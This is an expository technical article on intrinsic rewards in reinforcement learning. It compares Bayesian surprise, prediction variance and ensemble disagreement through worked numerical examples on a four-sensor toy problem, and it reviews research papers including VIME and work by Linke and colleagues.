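# Bayesian surprise, prediction variance and expected error as intrinsic rewards

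## What an intrinsic reward is and what a learner can be uncertain about

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and shifts toward the actions that bring more reward. The task usually supplies the reward, such as points in a game or a mark for a correct answer. An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes from its own learning or predictions. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires that this computation use only what the agent observes during its lifetime, and no hidden properties of the environment. Researchers use intrinsic rewards to make agents explore when a task gives little feedback, and to steer them toward experience they can learn from. Bayesian surprise, prediction variance and expected error are three such rewards, and they can send the same agent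 to different places.

### Four sensors

An agent has four sensors but can read only one at each step. The first always returns the same value, say 20. The second and third return a new random number each time, with a fixed mean of 0 and a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). The fourth returns its current level exactly, but that level drifts between steps by a random amount with variance 0.1. The agent has to keep its estimate for each sensor as close as possible to that sensor's true mean, and it starts without knowing which sensor is which. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) uses targets with the same noise and drift values to compare 14 intrinsic rewards.

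At the start the agent has to try every sensor, because a first reading of 0.6 looks the same whether the sensor is constant, noisy or drifting. After that, the value of another reading depends on the sensor. The constant sensor needs only one reading. On the noisy sensor the agent can average its readings, which gives an expected squared error of 1/n after n readings. After a hundred readings the error is 0.01, and the next reading reduces it by only about 0.0001. On the drifting sensor, the expected squared error grows by 0.1, a thousand times that reduction, for every step the agent doesn't read it, and a single reading removes all the accumulated error.

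An agent that reads the four sensors in rotation therefore has an average squared error of 0.15 on the drifting one: 0 on the step when it reads that sensor, then 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on the next three. If it reads that sensor on nine steps in ten, the average drops to 0.01. The tenth step is still useful, because a constant sensor may begin to drift and an agent that never reads it won't find out. Linke and colleagues recommend taking every action periodically for this reason, and they add that no action does harm, since each gives information about some target.

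The noisy sensors' readings never stop fluctuating, so an agent that treats unpredictability as a sign that there is more to learn may keep sampling them, just as it might keep watching a "noisy TV", a source of endless unpredictable but uninformative observations. Rewarding the agent for choosing whatever it has sampled least doesn't help either, because on these sensors a visit-counting reward leads back to sampling all four equally.

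### Two parts and one cycle

The agent consists of a prediction learner for each of the four sensors and a behaviour agent. Each learner estimates its sensor's mean from the readings it receives. The behaviour agent chooses which sensor to read and adjusts its choices to collect intrinsic reward. This reward substitutes for the real objective, which is the squared gap between estimate and true mean, averaged over all four sensors and all steps so far. The agent cannot observe that objective because it reads only one sensor per step, and a noisy sensor's reading differs from its mean.

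Suppose the behaviour agent chooses the drifting sensor after ignoring it for ten steps. The learner's estimate is 2.0 and the reading is 3.0, so the error (reading minus estimate) is +1.0. The learner moves its estimate by half the error, to 2.5. The agent then computes a reward from what just happened inside the learner. One simple candidate is the weight change, the absolute change in the learner's parameters after one update, which here is 0.5. The learners for the other three sensors do not update their estimates.

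The behaviour agent then adjusts how it chooses between sensors. The gradient bandit, one of two algorithms that Linke and colleagues used for this, keeps a preference number for each action. An action's probability is e raised to its preference, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all actions. Suppose all four preferences are 0, so that each sensor has a 25 per cent chance of being chosen. The drifting sensor is chosen and the reward is 0.5, the average reward so far is 0.1, and the behaviour agent's own step size is also 0.1. The preference for the drifting sensor rises by 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.25) = 0.03, and the other three fall by 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.1) × 0.25 = 0.01 each. The drifting sensor's chance on the next step is 25.8 per cent, so a strong preference takes many cycles to develop.

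### The update rule and the running average

The learner in that cycle followed a standard rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × error

The step size α (alpha) is the fraction of each error that the learner adds to its estimate. In the cycle it was 0.5. If the drifting sensor reads 3.3 on the following step, the error is 3.3 − 2.5 = 0.8 and the estimate moves to 2.9. With α at 0.1, the same two readings would have moved the estimate from 2.0 to 2.1 and then to 2.22, which is 1.08 below the latest reading.

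The advantage reverses on a noisy sensor, where the smaller α does better. If the estimate starts at 0, which is already correct, and the readings are +1 and then −1, a learner with α = 0.5 moves its estimate to 0.5 and then, after an error of −1.5, to −0.25. A learner with α = 0.1 moves its estimate to 0.1 and then to −0.01. The estimate never settles if α is fixed. Its expected squared error levels off at α/(2 − α) times the noise variance, a factor of 0.33 for the faster learner and 0.05 for the slower one. No single α suits all four sensors, so some learners lower their step size when updates bring no progress.

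This also affects the reward, because the fast learner on the noisy sensor makes large weight changes without learning anything. Linke and colleagues argue for fixing the learner rather than designing a reward that ignores these useless updates. They reason that if the system can detect when a learner is fitting noise, the learner can use the same measurement to learn more slowly. Their argument assumes that the designer is free to change the learner.

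Several intrinsic rewards need a summary of recent errors or predictions, since the latest value alone is too jumpy. The usual summary is the exponentially weighted average:

new average = (1 − β) × old average + β × newest value

The smoothing rate β (beta) is the weight of the newest value. The arithmetic is the same as in the update rule, but α controls how the learner follows the sensor, while β controls how the agent summarises the learner. With β = 0.1 and an average that starts at 0, the two errors from the drifting sensor, +1.0 and +0.8, move the average to 0.1 and then to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17. They accumulate because they have the same sign. The faster learner's errors on the noisy sensor, +1.0 and −1.5, have opposite signs and partly cancel, so the average goes to 0.1 and then to −0.06.

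With a smaller β, old values lose their weight more slowly. The weight of an old value halves about every seven updates at β = 0.1, and about every 700 at β = 0.001. Updates need not happen at every time step. Linke and colleagues keep separate statistics for each target and update them only when the behaviour agent selects that target. If the agent reads a sensor once in thirty steps, seven updates take 210 steps, and the reward recorded for that sensor may be long out of date.

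### Ignorance and noise

The sensors differ in how much an agent can still learn about them. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the two standard kinds of uncertainty by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may be at fifty-fifty on both, but could look up the word in a dictionary. Their uncertainty about the word is epistemic, which means that more data would remove it. Their uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, which means that it comes from randomness in the outcome and no amount of data would remove it.

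For a learner that makes the best use of its readings, the four sensors come out like this:

| Sensor | Expected squared error about the current mean, just after 100 readings | The same, after 100 more steps without a reading | Noise variance of a single reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy (each of two) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Drifting | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The first two numeric columns measure epistemic uncertainty, and the last measures aleatoric uncertainty. On the noisy sensors, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from noise. The drifting sensor deserves most of the agent's attention because its epistemic uncertainty keeps returning.

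The drifting sensor also shows that the kind of uncertainty depends on the question. Uncertainty about its current level is epistemic, because a reading removes it, but uncertainty about its next movement behaves like chance, because past readings don't help predict the direction. Hüllermeier and Waegeman say that neither kind is absolute, and that changing the model or the available inputs can turn one into the other. They add that even assessing the uncertainty becomes difficult for a coin whose bias may change between tosses.

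A single forecast does not show whether a learner's uncertainty comes from ignorance or noise. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a learner that knows a coin is fair with one that considers every possible bias equally likely. Both give heads a probability of one half, but only the second can learn about the coin by tossing it. An intrinsic reward meant to favour ignorance over noise must therefore depend on more than the forecast, such as how much the learner's beliefs change or whether several models disagree.

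Researchers do not agree on how to measure the epistemic part. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes conflicting schools that measure it by disagreement among models, by how many models remain plausible, or by distance from well-established data. A learner that has narrowed the constant sensor down to two candidates, −50 and +50, is very uncertain if we measure disagreement but nearly done learning if we count the remaining candidates. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that two words cannot cover all the distinct quantities researchers attach to them. The two terms still work well for the four sensors, where one can write down exactly what the agent does not know. In a large neural network these quantities must be estimated, and Bickford Smith and colleagues show that a popular estimate can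 be far off.

### The whole aim or a bonus

On the four sensors there is no task apart from learning, so the intrinsic reward is the agent's sole objective. Linke and colleagues studied that case and remarked that few others had. Most recent work they surveyed adds the intrinsic reward to a task reward as a bonus:

total reward = task reward + weight × intrinsic reward

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) and *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both write this weight as β, which is unrelated to the smoothing rate. According to the second paper, designers typically fix the weight and tune it by hand, although the right balance may vary across tasks, stages of training and states.

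Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for each reading of the constant sensor, while each reading of the drifting sensor gives an intrinsic reward of 0.5. If the intrinsic reward has a weight of 1, the agent does best to stay on the task. If the weight is 3, each reading of the drifting sensor is worth 1.5, and the agent does best to abandon the task. If the intrinsic reward were the only objective, tripling it would not change how the sensors rank.

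Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding an intrinsic bonus changes the problem the agent is solving, and that a lasting bonus may pull its final behaviour away from the best solution of the task. They want intrinsic rewards that fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings. If a sensor keeps drifting, the reward for learning about it never fades, because there is always something new to learn. A designer can shrink the bonus's weight over time or accept its effect on the agent's final behaviour. When learning is the whole aim, the agent needs a reward that persists for the drifting sensor.

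Papers differ on what counts as an intrinsic reward. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts rewards that a language model receives for putting its answer in the correct format as intrinsic. Those rewards may help training, but unlike the three signals in this report, they do not measure what the model has learned or how well it predicts.

### Three signals and their names

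Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation changes a learner's beliefs, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the probability distributions that represent those beliefs after and before the observation. Prediction variance can measure how much one learner's estimate has changed recently, how much several models disagree, or how wide a spread the learner expects in the next reading. Expected error is the magnitude of a running average of signed prediction errors, so it stays large while predictions are consistently too high or consistently too low.

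Other authors use all three names for other things. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, count 18 mathematical definitions of surprise. Some measure a change of belief, while others measure how wrong a prediction was. The second group includes absolute error, squared error and Shannon surprise, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the learner gave to what it observed. If a noisy sensor's first hundred readings average 0, an improbable reading of 3 has high Shannon surprise but shifts the average by only about 0.03. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, say that many studies use "surprise" and "novelty" more or less interchangeably, although the two are very different.

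The term "variance" is also ambiguous. Linke and colleagues use it for the variance of a learner's own prediction. Caron and colleagues use it for a reward that measures how far a model's prediction lies from the average prediction over possible models. Bickford Smith and colleagues derive variance as the squared error a learner expects from its best single guess, which includes noise.

The last quantity could also be called "expected error", and this ambiguity matters because it affects how an agent behaves. On a noisy sensor with a correct estimate, the signed errors average 0 and the squared errors average 1. An agent rewarded with the signed error therefore has no reason to stay at that sensor, while an agent rewarded with the squared error will get no more reward from any of the other three sensors once its estimates are good.

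## Bayesian surprise, which rewards a change of belief

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every hypothesis it considers. Its probabilities before an observation are the prior, and its probabilities afterwards are the posterior. To get from one to the other, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability which that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Bayesian surprise measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

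Bayesian surprise = KL(posterior || prior) = the average of log(posterior ÷ prior), weighted by the posterior

Bayesian surprise is 0 when an observation changes no probability, and it is never negative. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (2006), used this definition to predict where people look. They tracked the eyes of eight people watching video clips and computed the surprise of each image patch from simple features such as colour and motion. About 72 per cent of gaze shifts went to places with above-average surprise. This share rose to 84 per cent when all four viewers of a clip looked at the same place. Surprise also predicted gaze better than the five other measures they tried. These results are about human attention, so they don't establish whether an agent rewarded for surprise will learn well.

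### Television snow

An observation can be very improbable and still teach the learner nothing. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* (Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues, 2016) discusses Itti and Baldi's example of a television showing random black and white pixels, or "snow".

Suppose a viewer switching on a 10,000-pixel screen thinks there is a 0.001 probability that the signal has failed. If it has, each pixel is black or white at random, so any particular frame has a probability of 1 in 2 to the power of 10,000. A working channel would almost never show such noise. The first frame of noise therefore raises the probability of a failed signal from 0.001 to nearly 1, and the Bayesian surprise is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. The second frame has different pixels, but the viewer is already sure that the signal has failed, so the Bayesian surprise is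 almost 0.

Shannon surprise, the minus log probability of the frame, hardly changes. It is 6,938 nats for the first frame and 6,931 for the second, and it stays at 6,931 for as long as the snow lasts. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* gives an equation that accounts for the difference:

Shannon surprise = Bayesian surprise + remaining unpredictability

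The last term is the Shannon surprise of the observation under each hypothesis, averaged over the posterior. It measures how improbable the observation still is to a learner that has already updated on it. For the first frame of snow, the equation is 6,938 = 6.9 + 6,931, and for the second, 6,931 = 0 + 6,931. An agent rewarded for Shannon surprise would keep watching, whereas one rewarded for Bayesian surprise would have a reason to leave after the first frame.

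This protection depends on what the learner's hypotheses are about. Zarcone and colleagues mention a result from research on reading: the Shannon surprise of a word equals the KL divergence between a reader's beliefs about the whole utterance before and after that word. Each hypothesis is a complete utterance, which fixes every word in it, so no unpredictability remains once the hypothesis is known, and the two kinds of surprise are equal. The same would happen with snow if the learner's hypotheses were complete recordings of the evening's pixels. Every frame would rule out nearly all of them, and the learner would receive 6,931 nats of Bayesian surprise per frame. To avoid the noisy TV problem, a designer has to define beliefs over something stable, such as the state of the signal or the mean of a sensor.

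### A worked example with one sensor

Consider a sensor with a fixed but unknown mean and a noise variance of 1. The learner's prior for the mean is a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The prior and a single reading are equally precise, so the posterior mean lies halfway between 0 and the reading, and the posterior variance is 0.5. For two Gaussians the KL divergence has a closed form:

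surprise = ½ ln(old variance ÷ new variance) + (new variance + squared change in mean) ÷ (2 × old variance) − ½

A reading of 2 moves the mean by 1, and the surprise is 0.347 + 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.597 nats. A reading of 0 leaves the mean unchanged, and the surprise is 0.347 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.097 nats. The reading of 0 is exactly what the learner predicted, but it still changes the learner's beliefs by making it more certain that the mean is near 0. The extra 0.5 nats for the reading of 2 come entirely from the shift in the mean.

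| Reading | KL(posterior \|\| prior) | KL(prior \|\| posterior) | Shannon surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.097 | 0.153 | 1.266 |
| 2 | 0.597 | 1.153 | 2.266 |
| Average over the readings the learner expects | 0.347 | 0.653 | 1.766 |

The third column is included because KL divergence is not symmetric and authors differ on its direction. Itti and Baldi use KL(posterior || prior), as do Linke and colleagues. Modirshanechi and colleagues use KL(prior || posterior), as do Xu, McCane and Szymanski (2019) in *VASE*. *Human Perception of Surprise* (2018) attributes both forms to Itti and Baldi. The two forms rank these readings in the same order, but their values differ by a factor of up to two, so a bonus weight tuned for one will not suit the other.

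Xu and colleagues add the reversed form to Shannon surprise. The sum is the average Shannon surprise under the individual hypotheses, weighted by the prior, and an agent can compute it without first updating its beliefs. For a reading of 2, the sum is 1.153 + 2.266 = 3.419. They reward the agent with this sum minus a term for how uncertain its beliefs are. On a plane with a single rewarded point, an agent with their reward found the point after 26,663 steps, compared with 2,059,459 for an agent with no intrinsic reward. Each figure comes from one training run, and the plane had no noisy TV. On television snow, their reward would include 6,931 nats for every frame, which is the problem Bayesian surprise was supposed to avoid.

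### Information gain

The 0.347 in the last row of the table is half of ln 2. It is the learner's information gain, which is the Bayesian surprise it should expect before it takes the reading. The learner's uncertainty about the mean has a variance of 1, and the noise adds another 1, so it expects readings with mean 0 and variance 2. The surprise of a reading x is 0.097 + x²/8. Since x² averages 2, the expected surprise is 0.097 + 0.25 = 0.347. The reversed KL averages 0.653 instead, so information gain equals expected surprise only for KL(posterior || prior).

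Caron and colleagues credit information gain to work Lindley published in 1956. They define it as a fall in entropy, which is the average Shannon surprise of a distribution and measures its spread. The worked example halves the variance of a Gaussian, which lowers its entropy by half of ln 2, or about 0.347, whatever the reading. The Bayesian surprise varies around that value from one reading to the next.

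For a single observation, the fall in entropy and the Bayesian surprise can even have opposite signs. Suppose a learner is 90 per cent sure that a sensor is constant, and an odd reading lowers that to 50 per cent. Its entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.693 nats, so the fall in entropy is −0.368 nats, while the Bayesian surprise is 0.511 nats. An agent rewarded for the fall in entropy would be penalised for discovering that it had been wrong. Caron and colleagues define the reward for a single step as this fall in entropy, but for planning they use its expected value, which cannot be negative.

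With Gaussian beliefs and noise, the expected value is simple to calculate:

information gain = ½ ln(1 + variance of the belief ÷ variance of the noise)

On one of the noisy sensors from the four-sensor example, the belief has a variance of about 0.01 after a hundred readings, so the expected information gain from another reading is ½ ln(1.01), or about 0.005 nats. The agent can calculate this before it chooses a sensor, but it can calculate the Bayesian surprise itself only after it has seen the reading and updated its beliefs.

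Caron and colleagues compute the same number in another way because it needs no trial updates. They take the entropy of the learner's overall prediction for the next observation and subtract the average entropy of the predictions under each hypothesis. In the worked example, the overall prediction has an entropy of 1.766 nats, and the prediction under each hypothesis has 1.419, because fixing the mean leaves only the noise uncertain. The difference is again 0.347 nats.

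#### Whose expectations count

The average surprise must be taken over the readings that the learner expects, and Caron and colleagues define it that way. Linke and colleagues prove a theorem that equates information gain with expected surprise, but they average over the true distribution of readings. The two averages agree only if the learner's predictions match that distribution, and a learner with much left to find out usually predicts inaccurately.

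Suppose the sensor in the worked example has a true mean of 3. The average of x² is then 10, and the first reading produces an average surprise of 1.35 nats, nearly four times what the learner calculated. If the true mean is 0, the average surprise is 0.22 nats. In both cases the learner misjudges how far its beliefs will move, but the movement reflects something real about the sensor.

A wrong assumption about noise does more damage. Suppose the true mean is 0 and the true noise variance is 100, but the learner still assumes a noise variance of 1. The first reading then produces an average surprise of 12.6 nats, whereas a learner that knew the true noise variance would expect 0.005. The misinformed learner moves its estimate halfway to a nearly worthless reading and receives a large reward for it, because Bayesian surprise can distinguish ignorance from noise only as well as the learner's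 model does.

### From surprise to weight change

Many prediction learners keep a single estimate and no distribution around it. To apply Bayesian surprise to one of these, Linke and colleagues treat the estimate as the centre of a Gaussian whose variance never changes. The two variances in the closed form are then equal, the logarithm is 0, and most of the rest cancels:

surprise = (change in estimate)² ÷ (2 × variance)

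If the variance is 1, a learner that moves its estimate from 2.0 to 2.5 has a surprise of 0.125. Measuring surprise then only requires comparing the weights before and after an update.

The simplification drops the part of surprise that comes from growing certainty. In the worked example, it gives 0.5 instead of 0.597 for a reading of 2, and zero for a reading of 0. It also makes the variance easy to forget, because dividing by a fixed variance doesn't change how two updates to the same learner rank. But the variance matters when an agent compares different sensors. If one sensor reports in centimetres instead of metres, its weight changes grow a hundredfold, while the KL divergence stays the same because the variance rescales with them. Itti and Baldi list this invariance among the advantages of KL divergence.

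The weight-change reward that Linke and colleagues recommend uses the absolute change instead of the square. They justify this with the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak than a Gaussian, and state that the KL divergence between two Laplace distributions of equal width b is d/b, where d is the absolute change. The exact divergence is d/b + e^(−d/b) − 1, which is roughly linear in d only when d is much larger than b, and roughly proportional to d² when d is small. Absolute weight change is best seen as a convenient stand-in for Bayesian surprise that rewards small updates relatively more than Bayesian surprise itself does.

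Both versions measure information only if the learner stops updating on noise. Suppose a sensor has a noise variance of 1, and the reward is the squared formula with the belief's variance again set to 1. A learner with a fixed step size α of 0.5 earns an average of 0.167 per reading, and one with α at 0.1 earns 0.005, both indefinitely. A learner that averages all its readings has a step size that shrinks as 1/n, so by the hundredth reading it earns only 0.00005. The sensor is equally uninformative in all three cases, but the largest reward is more than 3,000 times the smallest because the learners' step sizes differ.

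Linke and colleagues pair weight change, as an intrinsic reward, with a self-adjusting learner, which lowers its step size on noise. They describe self-adjustment as a scale, with an exact Bayesian learner at one end and a learner that updates at random at the other. The closer a learner is to the Bayesian end, the better its weight changes reflect information gain. They offer this as motivation and say they do not yet have theoretical claims about the approximation.

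### An approximation for learners without beliefs

Linke and colleagues also tested a fuller version of Bayesian surprise, in which the variance can change. They attached a makeshift belief to an ordinary learner, built from three quantities that they updated each time the agent read the sensor.

The first is a decayed count of readings:

new count = (1 − β) × old count + 1

With a smoothing rate β of 0.1 this count levels off at 10, so the belief never becomes more certain than ten readings would justify. That keeps it open to change if the sensor drifts. The next is a running estimate of the variance of the readings:

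new variance = (1 − β) × old variance + β × (reading − old estimate) × (reading − new estimate)

Linke and colleagues divide this variance by the count to get the variance of the belief, which they keep at or above 0.01. They use the learner's own estimate as the mean of the belief, whereas a true Bayesian learner would calculate a posterior mean.

Suppose β is 0.1, the count has reached 10, the running variance is 1 and the estimate is 0, which is correct. The belief then has a variance of 0.1. After a noisy reading of 1, a learner with α = 0.1 moves its estimate to 0.1, the running variance falls to 0.99, and the belief's variance falls to 0.099. The closed form gives a surprise of 0.05. A learner with α = 0.5 moves its estimate to 0.5 after the same reading, and its surprise is 1.25, or 25 times as much. Because the approximation takes its mean from the learner, a learner that overreacts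 to noise also inflates the surprise. Linke and colleagues present the method as a reasonable, simple strategy and do not claim that it is ideal.

#### The printed formula

Anyone who wants to reuse this reward should not copy the formula from the paper. In the version on the preprint server arXiv, it reads:

log₂(new variance ÷ old variance) + (old variance + squared change in mean) ÷ (2 × new variance) − ½

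For a belief whose variance falls from 1 to 0.5 while its mean stays the same, the formula's terms are −1, +1 and −0.5. They total −0.5, which is impossible because a KL divergence cannot be negative. The correct value is 0.097, the same as for the reading of 0 in the worked example.

Linke and colleagues changed the first term to ½ log₂ in their manuscript for the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. The same case then gives 0, which is a possible value for a KL divergence but is wrong here because the belief has changed. If the variance falls from 1 to 0.7, the revised formula gives −0.04. The formula is still wrong because it combines a base-2 logarithm with terms that require a natural logarithm.

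With ½ ln in that place, the formula becomes a valid KL divergence, but it is KL(prior || posterior), the reverse of the definition that both versions state in the text. The theoretical section of each version also uses the reversed layout and mistakenly omits the ½ in front of the logarithm. These errors don't affect the reduction to squared weight change, because with equal variances the logarithm is 0 and both directions give the same result.

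Under the arXiv formula, a reading that makes the learner more certain can have a negative score, which is worse than the 0 for a reading that leaves the belief unchanged. The code behind the experiments may have used a correct formula.

### VIME and beliefs about network weights

A sensor's mean is one number, but an agent in a complicated environment may need a neural network with thousands of weights to predict the effects of its actions. Rein Houthooft and colleagues extended Bayesian surprise to that case with *VIME* (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration, 2016). Their network predicts the next state from the current state and the action. It is Bayesian, meaning it has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each.

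Exact Bayesian updating is impractical for such a network, so VIME uses variational inference, which replaces the true posterior with the closest distribution of a simpler kind, in this case an independent Gaussian for each weight. *Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model* (2018), which applies a similar method to a compressed representation of the environment, describes the calculation. After the agent acts and observes the next state, it estimates how that observation changes the distribution over the weights, using a single gradient step that accounts for curvature as well as slope. The agent receives KL(updated weights || previous weights) as an intrinsic reward on top of the task reward.

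Because the Gaussians are independent, the total surprise is the sum of the one-dimensional formula over all the weights. If 10,000 weights each move by a hundredth of their standard deviation, and their variances stay the same, the total is 0.5 nats. A shift of 0.1 in a single weight contributes 0.005 nats if the weight's standard deviation is 1, but 0.5 nats if it is 0.1. The reward is therefore high when an observation changes weights whose values had seemed nearly certain.

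In 2016 Houthooft and colleagues reported that VIME did significantly better than heuristic exploration methods on a range of continuous control tasks, in which an agent steers a simulated body or vehicle. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) kept VIME's reward and the algorithm that improves the agent's behaviour, but replaced the independent Gaussians over the weights with a richer distribution. Exploration became considerably more efficient on all three tasks tested, and the researchers attributed the gain to better modelling of uncertainty. This fits the example of the misjudged noise, where the quality of the reward depended on the quality of the beliefs used to compute it.

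Xu and colleagues point out that VIME is also slow to train, because each reward requires a forward and a backward pass through the Bayesian network. They cite work by Achiam and Sastry in which Shannon surprise ran faster than VIME but explored less well.

### When the reward fades

VIME came without a proof that its reward would disappear once the agent had learned its environment. In 2025, Caron and colleagues developed a general theory of information-based rewards. They assume that the next state is a fixed function of the current state and action, plus Gaussian noise, and that the learner starts with a prior over possible functions and noise levels.

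The first result is that the information gain from a further observation converges to zero as data accumulate, provided two conditions hold. The prior must give some probability to models arbitrarily close to the true one, and the data must be sufficient to distinguish the true model from models that are far from it. The posterior then concentrates around the truth, and further observations change it little. As a corollary, if an agent receives the information gain as a bonus, the value of each state, bonus included, converges to its value in the original task, so the bonus eventually stops pulling the agent away from the best solution.

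How fast this happens depends on how complicated the function is. For one standard family of priors, called Gaussian processes, Caron and colleagues derive a rate of

n^(−1 ÷ (2 + d/s))

where n is the number of observations, d is the number of input dimensions and s measures the smoothness of the function (they write it as α). With two dimensions and a smoothness of 2 the exponent is −1/3, so halving the reward takes eight times as much data. With ten dimensions the exponent is −1/7 and halving takes 128 times as much. The noisy sensor is much easier because it has only a single number to learn, and the information gain from its readings falls roughly as 1/(2n). The rate assumes that the agent samples passively, and Caron and colleagues note that active choice of data can sometimes improve on it. Even so, "converges to zero" may describe a bonus that lasts for most of a training run.

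The drifting sensor falls outside the theory because its mean is not fixed. If its noise variance is 0.01 and the agent reads it at every step, the drift restores the variance of the agent's belief to about 0.11 before each reading. Each reading then yields about 1.24 nats of surprise, however many the agent has already taken. The example needs some noise because a noiseless reading would shrink the belief to a single point and make the surprise infinite. The corollary therefore does not rule out a lasting bonus for an agent with a separate task.

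The proof also concerns an ideal learner with exact beliefs, which a large neural network does not have. To get a practical reward, Caron and colleagues train an ensemble, a set of separate networks that each predict a distribution over the next state, and treat the networks as samples from the posterior. They estimate information gain as in the worked example, by subtracting the average entropy of the networks' individual predictions from the entropy of their pooled prediction. The estimate is large when the networks disagree.

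The first test was a simple regression problem with extra noise in the middle of the range. The entropy of the pooled prediction peaked in the noisy region, although the networks had plenty of data there. The estimated information gain stayed low there because the networks had all learned to predict the same wide spread.

Caron and colleagues then used the estimate for planning. Their method uses the ensemble to generate several imagined sequences of actions and outcomes from the agent's current state, and adds the estimated information gain to the predicted task reward at every imagined step. It trains the agent's behaviour on these sequences, so the agent can head for an informative state several moves away. VIME can reward an agent for reaching an informative state only after it gets there. Caron and colleagues report that their method substantially outperformed the alternatives they tested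 in environments with rare task rewards or none. They tested the planner and the reward together, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from information gain alone.

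## Prediction variance, which rewards unsettled or conflicting predictions

Caron and colleagues had to estimate entropies to turn an ensemble's predictions into a reward. Many agents use variance instead, which is simpler to compute. The term "prediction variance" can mean any of three quantities, which require different inputs and can give very different rewards for the same sensor.

| Quantity | What the agent needs | Formula |
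|---|---|---|
| Variance of the estimate over time | One learner's present and past estimates | Weighted average of (estimate − average estimate)² over a recent window |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several models' predictions for the same action | Average of (member's prediction − ensemble average)² |
| Total predictive variance | A prediction and an expected noise variance from each model | Ensemble disagreement + average noise variance |

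An agent can compute disagreement and total predictive variance before it acts, because neither depends on the next reading. The variance of its estimate over time, however, changes only after a reading.

### One learner's estimate over time

Linke and colleagues include this quantity among their 14 rewards under the name "Variance of Prediction". The agent keeps a running average of the learner's estimates. Around that average it keeps the same kind of running variance that the approximation to Bayesian surprise keeps for a sensor's readings:

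new variance = (1 − β) × old variance + β × (estimate − old average) × (estimate − new average)

The learner with α = 0.5 moved its estimate of the drifting sensor from 2.0 to 2.5 and then to 2.9. With β = 0.1, an average that starts at 2.0 and a variance that starts at 0, the first move gives a variance of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.0225, and the second raises it to 0.085. On the noisy sensor, the same kind of learner moved its estimate from 0 to 0.5 and then to −0.25. The first move again gives 0.0225 because the estimate moved the same distance, but the second raises the variance only to 0.028.

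A single move of the estimate therefore cannot show whether the learner is learning or reacting to noise. Over many steps, drift carries the estimate further away, while noise keeps it near the same place. If the agent reads one sensor at every step, the reward settles on average at 0.42 for the drifting sensor and 0.29 for the noisy one. This gap widens with a longer memory and reverses if the memory is short enough. If the learner averaged all its readings, its estimate for the noisy sensor would settle and its reward there would fade to zero.

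The variance may also be high because the estimate is following a jump. Suppose a sensor has read 0 for a long time and then switches permanently to 10. One target in Linke and colleagues' larger test makes similar jumps from time to time. The learner's estimate goes to 5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on. With β = 0.1, the variance peaks at 21.3 on the eighth reading, when the estimate is already 9.96. The reward is highest when the agent has almost nothing left to learn, because the window still contains the old estimates.

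### Training several models and comparing them

Ensemble disagreement avoids this lag by comparing models with each other instead of comparing one model with its past. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) trained an ensemble of five neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and the action. Each network started with different weights and trained on its own bootstrap sample, drawn at random with replacement from the agent's experience.

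To score an action, the agent gets a prediction from each of the five networks. Suppose they predict 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6. The average is 1.2, and the squared distances from it are 0.16, 0.04, 0, 0.04 and 0.16. The average of these squared distances, 0.08, is the intrinsic reward. The agent then acts, adds the outcome to its data and retrains the networks. If the new data bring their predictions closer together, the same action gets a smaller reward next time.

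Implementations scale the reward differently. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) divides by the number of members minus one, which makes the reward in this example 0.10. When each prediction is a list of numbers, Pathak and colleagues add up the variances of all the entries, whereas *InDRiVE* (2025), which uses disagreement to train a driving agent, averages them. With 200 entries, the sum is 200 times the average.

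### Why noise drops out, and how quickly

The law of total variance relates disagreement to the spread that the agent should expect in the next observation:

total predictive variance = variance of the members' means + average of the members' noise variances

If the five members above each expect a noise variance of 1, the total is 0.08 + 1 = 1.08. As the members learn the sensor's mean, their disagreement falls towards 0 and the total falls towards 1. An agent rewarded for the total would keep reading the noisy sensor, while one rewarded for disagreement would eventually stop. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, apply the same split to predictions of future reward. They note that the split follows from algebra alone, so it holds whether or not the members represent Bayesian beliefs.

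Noise still affects disagreement through the training data. If each member averages its own n independent readings, its mean differs from the true one by an error with this variance:

variance across members ≈ noise variance ÷ n

After 100 readings of a sensor with a noise variance of 1, the disagreement is about 0.01. With a noise variance of 100, the agent needs 10,000 readings to reach the same level. Bootstrap samples from one shared set of n readings give nearly the same result. A very noisy source can therefore hold the agent's attention for a long time, although the reward eventually fades.

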